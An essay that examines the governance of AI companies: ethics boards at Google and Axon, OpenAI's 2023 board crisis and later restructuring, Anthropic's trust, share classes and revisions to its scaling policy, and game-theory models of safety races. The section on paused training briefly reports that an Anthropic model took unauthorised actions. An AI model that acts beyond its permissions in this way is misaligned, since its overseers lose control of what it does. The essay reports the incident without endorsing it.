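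Other employees in London began a union drive in May, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab. A union could reduce the personal risk of objecting, because someone who speaks for hundreds of members is harder to dismiss than a lone employee. Google has declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. Even if the employees win recognition through the statutory process, British law would oblige Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. They would still need Google's agreement to have any say over military contracts or the release of a model.

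## Ethics boards and boards with legal power

Employees who object to a launch can lose their jobs over it. One argument for a board of outsiders is that its members have careers elsewhere and so have less to fear. Most such boards can only advise, but a few have legally enforceable powers written into the company's charter, such as the right to choose its directors.

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

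Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, described it as a complement to the company's internal process for applying its AI principles. Google chose the eight members. According to Adams, in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*, they were to meet four times that year and make recommendations, which Google would have been free to ignore.

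The council never met. One invitee declined, and Google employees petitioned against another, Kay Coles James, who led a right-wing think tank. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google ended the council in an editor's note above its announcement and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. Google staffed the responsible-AI centre it set up two years later with its own employees.

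Commercial pressure had little to do with Google abolishing the council, since the dispute was about who sat on it and the protest came from Google's own staff. But Google could abolish the council by editing a blog post, so the council could not have resisted the company over a product.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a more established board. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members said they had influenced some of Axon's decisions for a time, such as keeping facial recognition out of its cameras. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) recounts that in spring 2022 a majority of the board opposed arming drones with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon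 would develop the drones anyway and suggested installing them in schools.

Nine of the board's 13 members resigned on 6 June, saying that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon paused the project, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). In a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith called it "unfortunate" that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. The next year Axon bought a maker of military drones.

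The members' public resignation worked, at least for a while, after their private advice had failed. But board members can resign only once, and when Axon looked for a drone company to buy, the nine people most likely to object had already left.

### Why OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board had far more formal power. It controlled the whole company, chose its own members, and had a duty to put its mission of safe and beneficial AI ahead of any investor. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was returning, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

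The board lost because other people controlled almost everything that made OpenAI valuable, not because anyone had legally overruled it. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their discretion.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many were loyal to him. They also had money at stake, because his dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. The investors also pressed for his return.

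Microsoft made the employees' threat credible. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and according to the employees' letter, it had also promised jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. The employees could therefore move together to a company that already had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Otherwise, hundreds of people would have had to look for work separately, and some would surely have stayed.

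Keeping Altman out could therefore have left the directors with an almost empty company while its former staff built the same models at Microsoft, with no non-profit overseeing them. For that reason, even a director who cared only about the mission might have agreed to reinstate him.

The board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave staff no example of Altman being less than candid, and it went through two interim chief executives in three days. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, then signed the employees' letter. Helen Toner, another director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors had given examples like this in the first hours, they might have kept the support of some staff.

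The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the crisis didn't directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Employees might have reacted differently to a frightening test result than to an unexplained sacking, but they would still have had shares to sell, and Microsoft could still have offered them jobs.

### The 2025 restructuring

The crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the equity and kept the right to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys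 general of Delaware and California conditionally agreed not to object.

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), its directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost $1 billion in sales and slightly reduce the chance of a serious cyberattack. An ordinary board could weigh the lost sales against the lower risk, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the lost sales. They could get round the rule by deciding that the delay isn't a safety question, or that the mission depends on OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals.

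The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, attends the company's board meetings and receives "all director information regarding safety and security", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Toner's board had no explicit promise of such information, though directors generally have a right to ask for it.

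Delaware also required the foundation to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The foundation had a year to comply. It appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, published by the newsletter Obsolete, reports that the foundation's directors must check in with the attorneys general twice a year, and the company's senior people must do so every quarter. The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights. The attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions.

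Critics doubt that the foundation will ever use its powers. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of the non-profit ever imposing its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal is arguably a counterexample, though not an encouraging one. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement was stronger than earlier proposals. But she added that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who aren't on the company's board can raise a problem with the others but can't outvote them.

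### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors, who can halt a release or dismiss the chief executive, though the trust itself can do neither. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove certain directors. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, the stock entitled it to fill one of the board's five seats, rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust is entitled to fill four.

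Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, who now elect their successors to one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from 2024, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic hadn't published. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), found no provision for this in the company's certificate of incorporation. It concluded that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in October 2026.

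The trust had by then chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trust lacked its majority for months only because it hadn't filled a seat.

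The trust has also had vacancies. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees hold no shares, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Making trustees wait a few years before joining Anthropic would remove much of that incentive.

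Kahn lists the remaining trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. None is known mainly for AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, who now serves on OpenAI's foundation, was one of the trust's original members.

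### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and added two classes of stock that affect the trust. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Issuing more ordinary shares doesn't dilute the founders' votes, so an investor who bought 40 per cent of the ordinary shares still couldn't elect a director against the founders' wishes. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the other shareholders (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

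Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which lets them vote on a few matters, one of which weakens the trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors has "designated" status. If the trust nominates someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees. The trust therefore has a free choice over only three of seven seats, one short of a majority. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so an executive helps decide whether to challenge the trust's choice of a director who supervises her.

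The employee vote has some merit. In 2023, OpenAI's directors learned how little support they had only after they had nearly destroyed the company, whereas Anthropic's trust could lose a vote over a director and carry on. Anthropic's staff may also care more about safety than its investors do. But many employees own shares in the company, which has an expected value of $1.5 trillion, and they would be voting on who supervises it.

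The listing also clarified how the trust could end. The founders can give up control ten years after the listing, and lose it automatically if fewer than three of them remain. The trust then continues until 85 per cent of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it withdraws with the board's approval. Holders of just over 15 per cent could therefore block a vote to end it.

Anthropic's trustees can advise and can replace directors, but the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which it can do only indirectly. Frazier also found no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

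### Which powers hold under pressure

| Board | Who appoints members | What they may see | What they may block | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | What Google showed them | Nothing | Google |
| Axon's board, 2022 | Axon | Plans on which Axon consulted them | Nothing | Axon |
| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2023 | Existing directors | Company information, though managers left things out | Any decision, and could dismiss the chief executive | Other directors |
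| OpenAI's safety committee, since 2025 | Foundation's board | Safety and security information that directors receive | A release | Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's trust, since its listing | Existing trustees | What it needs to advise on major decisions | Nothing directly; elects four of seven directors | Trustees, when terms end; 85% of ordinary shareholders can end the trust after founder control |

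OpenAI's directors in 2023 had almost complete protection against removal, but most of them still lost their seats. Rules about who can vote out a board don't protect it when the staff and the main supplier can leave together. Anthropic's founder shares have the same limitation. They should protect very well against impatient investors, but they don't stop researchers from quitting, and they don't help the trust if the founders themselves want to deploy quickly.

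The power to stop one release is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A month's delay is annoying but doesn't threaten anyone's career or cancel a share sale, so employees have much less reason to revolt. On this point, OpenAI's committee is better designed than the board that sacked Altman. It is also better designed than Anthropic's trust, whose main power is to replace directors, because the model might already be on sale by the time a new director had read the test results.

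OpenAI's committee also has the backing of two state attorneys general, who have a signed agreement with the company. When Axon broke its promise to consult its advisers, they could only complain in public. If OpenAI stopped sending Kolter safety information, he could report it to the two states. That would help only if he knew information was missing and the states were willing to sue one of the world's most valuable companies.

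Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust has publicly blocked anything against management's wishes. They may have prevailed in private, since a chief executive who expects a veto will often delay a model without being told to. But of the boards in the table, only Axon's is known to have stopped a product, and it had no legal power.

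## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's trust can stop a model only by replacing directors. From September 2023 to February 2026, the company also had a published promise to pause, regardless of who sat on its board. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the research organisation GovAI published.

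### How the promise worked

The policy was built on if-then commitments. If a model reached a defined level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined until it knew more about models that capable. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it had to wait. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the 2023 wording: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

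Biological weapons are the best example, because Anthropic's models may have reached that threshold. The danger is that a model could significantly help someone with only an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of the policy, it explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, since a model can answer questions about a pathogen without being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

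In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models as a precaution. These include classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also controls which trusted users get exemptions, pays outsiders to find ways round its defences, and guards against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If the classifiers hadn't been ready, the company would have had to delay the model or break its policy. It says this pressure led it to build better classifiers, so the promise had some effect even though it never forced a pause.

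Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet. The month it activated ASL-3, it published version 2.2, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. The company reasoned that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick the public version than to obtain a stolen copy. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is a sensible correction or just convenient for the company. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) also admits some small lapses in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The next version extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

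### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the company's old commitments are now in the second group.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready at a threshold | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause |
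| Simple chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Theft of models by foreign states | Protection required at higher levels | Recommendation to the industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Written case that misalignment risks are under control | Required at that threshold | Recommendation to the industry |

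These changes lowered what Anthropic had promised for more capable models but didn't weaken any safeguard already in use. Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explanation.

Anthropic changed the research threshold two weeks after deciding that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. It admitted at the time that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Despite that conclusion, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Under version 3.0, the next model would have to be much more capable before the threshold applied.

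### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish more about its plans and reasoning. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. By April it had met two goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Starting a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

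Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a risk report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significant extra risks. The report must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals are already creating, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too, which, on paper, makes it harder to use competition as an excuse.

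Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model (one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has been cut so much by Anthropic for public release that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and can publish criticism of the company. In February, Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials.

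Anthropic issued three smaller updates that spring:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defines the research threshold as a doubling of progress in AI capabilities overall, not of researchers' productivity; states that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the trust |
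| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; adjusts how Anthropic reports on individual models between risk reports |

Version 3.2 matters most because it lets a body outside management ask for a second opinion. Williams and Freund had complained in March that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The sentence about pausing in version 3.1 added nothing, since any company is free to stop work on its own product.

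### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to version 3.0 keeps part of the old promise. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. If only one rival adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or release.

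These rules don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careful and others aren't. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals at the frontier, and three can show that their models are safe enough but the fourth can't. Neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and one of its rivals lacks strong safeguards.

Clear leads are also rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

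### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Suppose it stopped training for a year because it couldn't yet protect its models from foreign intelligence services. Rivals with weaker security would still build equally dangerous models, and Anthropic would lose the advanced models it needs for safety research and much of its influence over the industry.

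Anthropic's other two reasons were that a pause would be hard to justify to anyone else while the evidence of danger was so ambiguous, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. It cites a report by the think tank RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause. The judgement about Opus 4.6 is the kind of decision this incentive could distort.

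The argument depends on Anthropic doing more good by staying at the frontier than harm by speeding up the race. Amodei (2026) acknowledges this tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". No one has tested what a lone pause would do, and Anthropic conceded in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

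A pause might also change what others do. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted governments or rivals to act. They doubt that a risk report would have the same effect, even one in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and said it would release the model anyway. Anthropic would reply that other companies won't stop for evidence that even Anthropic finds unclear. That is a fair point about biology, where the tests have been inconclusive, but it would be weaker after an obvious incident.

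Anthropic's own logic implies that only governments can solve the problem, so the company should be pressing hard for regulation. Williams and Freund thought in March that it wasn't pressing hard enough, though Amodei has since proposed federal legislation.

Other developers can make the same argument. OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a risky model. If every company points to a less careful one, none has to pause. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, expects Anthropic to use the behaviour of others as an excuse in almost every case where stopping would be expensive.

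### A broken promise or a bad policy

Whether Anthropic broke its promise is a separate question from whether version 3.0 is worse than the previous version, because a company can break a promise to adopt a better policy.

Anthropic can say that it never promised unconditionally to pause. It always reserved the right to revise the policy, and in the original commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires" a pause, which is softer than an outright pledge. The 2023 version also had an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posing a serious risk. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but would admit how dangerous AI systems, including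 its own, had become and press the American government to act.

But Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to take the promise literally. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic in advance. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

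The escape clause doesn't justify the change either. It applied if a rival crossed a threshold first, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross first. Anthropic also said that the situation it feared hadn't arisen, so it wasn't using the clause when it dropped the rule. It broke a promise that people had reasonably relied on. Mowshowitz gives it credit for doing so openly, and before it had a model that the rule required it to hold back. He thinks this showed more integrity than quietly ignoring the rule later, but that Anthropic should still lose some trust.

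The policy itself is easier to defend. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a strict one that the company would abandon under pressure. They also valued the risk reports, because no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything extra in return.

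Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is the best evidence for keeping the old promise. The company built strong classifiers partly because it couldn't launch certain models without them. A roadmap goal puts less pressure on managers, since the only penalty for missing it is embarrassment. Anthropic could have kept some of the old promise's pressure without committing to an indefinite pause. Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum level of staff or investment for the roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability.

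Some of Anthropic's critics accept both complaints. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should answer for having made the promise.

### The Pentagon

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, but only the timing connects it to the weakened pledge. The Next Web lists the pledge alongside the Pentagon's decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk, both in the first half of the year. Anthropic's stated reasons for the change were rivals, ambiguous tests and the lack of regulation, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. A company trying to placate the Pentagon would also have been more likely to give way in the dispute itself, and Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for standing its ground. The administration's hostility to regulation played some part,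 since Anthropic cited the political climate as a reason for the rewrite, but that is a much broader influence than a dispute with one department.

### Training stops, and a researcher leaves

Within months of dropping its promise, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents it reported in late July, in one of which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work. Those criteria worked much like the old policy, because they made that work wait until the safeguards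 were ready.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable. By this account, Anthropic promised to pause when a pause would have done little good, and withdrew the promise less than seven months before its chief executive called for a slowdown. But he was calling for a coordinated slowdown, which is compatible with the argument against pausing alone.

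That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. He later spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people were there to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Coxon's resignation is evidence of unease inside the company, but it isn't clear that the February rewrite influenced his decision.

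Days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them argued it had pushed the wider industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, addressed some of these concerns. He defended Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry towards safer practices and rejected a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". But he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Nolan noted that the wait was far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wanted the law to require for significantly more powerful models.

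### What Anthropic paused in November

The same essay described several delays, which news reports sometimes conflated. Two accurate reports led with different delays. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a halt to the general release of new models, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) led with a delay to training.

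Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Separately, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models needed. It had also restricted its staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both decisions. The six-week delay in that headline applies to pretraining, while the pause in releases is to last until the classifiers improve. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier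 Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers kept access to the existing models.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This is a bigger commitment than a pause alone, because people who would otherwise make models more capable are working on safety.

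| | Promise dropped in February | Pauses announced in November |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model outruns the safeguards its published level requires | Management decides that safeguards aren't good enough |
| What stops | Training, release or both | Pretraining of the next model, general release of new ones and wider staff use of one |
| How long | Until the required safeguards are in place | At least six weeks for pretraining; until classifiers improve for releases |
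| How Anthropic can end it early | Revise the policy or invoke the escape clause | Decide to resume |

The pause in releases is very close to what the old promise would have produced. Anthropic held back its more capable models because it judged that its classifiers were too weak for them. Unlike under the old promise, it hadn't told anyone in advance what standard the classifiers had to meet. If it resumes releases in January, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company lost patience. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic, including METR, may be able to find out, but they too would need a standard to judge against. Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time".

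The delay to pretraining also suggests that Anthropic objects to pausing alone only when the pause is long. It stopped without waiting for its rivals, so it evidently believes it can withstand pausing alone for six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The promise Anthropic dropped had no time limit, and protecting models from the most capable foreign intelligence services could take years. Anthropic could answer many of its critics by promising a short pause, of perhaps two months, whenever a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready.

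Six weeks looks less significant given how fast Anthropic is working. ABC News reported that METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

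METR's estimate also resembles the threshold in version 3.1, which is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, although the estimate covers a narrower range of tasks and uses a different baseline. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed that threshold, the current policy would call for more ambitious security work and, in some cases, an outside review. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it could meet much stricter security requirements.

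Mowshowitz wrote in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period, at significant sacrifice to itself, he would publicly admit that he had misjudged it. Six weeks is short for an extended pause, and it is hard to measure how much Anthropic sacrificed. In December, he wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't. Investors didn't punish the company for waiting. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, although rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated all weekend and may have affected the price.

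## Whether voluntary commitments hold when they cost money

A safety promise is easy to keep until a rival is about to launch first. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause largely because its competitors hadn't made the same one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking a rule whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept it.

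### What cutting tests is worth

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, share a market worth $20 billion and are each finishing a new model. Full testing takes four months. A company that cuts it to one month can launch early and take $7 billion of sales from a rival that is still testing, but it should expect to lose $3 billion to refunds, repairs and lawsuits when the model malfunctions. If both cut their testing, they launch together and neither takes sales from the other.

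| | Birch tests fully | Birch cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests fully | $10bn each | Alder $3bn, Birch $14bn |
| Alder cuts testing | Alder $14bn, Birch $3bn | $7bn each |

Alder and Birch each earn $4 billion more by cutting testing, whatever the other does. So both cut it, and each earns $3 billion less than if both had tested. The table leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a hospital whose records an AI agent deletes.

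A promise to test fully changes nothing here unless breaking it costs the company more, on average, than the $4 billion it gains. A regulator that caught half of all breaches would therefore need fines above $8 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would reduce the gain to $3.999 billion, although a company might fear the publicity more than the fine.

Buyers can also make full testing the more profitable choice. If cutting tests gained a company $4 billion but lost it $5 billion in sales to banks and hospitals, the company would be $1 billion better off testing fully. But those buyers would need to know which model had passed its tests. If only a fifth of them could tell, the company would lose $1 billion in sales and come out $3 billion ahead by cutting tests.

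The companies could instead agree that each will test fully as long as the other does. If Birch cheats, it gains $4 billion on that launch, but Alder then stops testing too, and Birch earns $3 billion less on every later launch. After two more launches, Birch has lost more than it gained. But if Birch could cheat on three launches before Alder noticed, it would gain $12 billion, and Alder would have to retaliate for four launches to cancel that out. Such an agreement therefore needs inspectors who work faster than the companies release models. It also needs to include every serious competitor, since a third company outside the agreement could take sales from both.

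### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general version, in which any number of teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

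The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The parameter *e* measures enmity between the teams. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, so all *n* teams choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety level once the gain equals the cost, which happens when

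*s* = µ / (*en*).

The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. The table gives the risk for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

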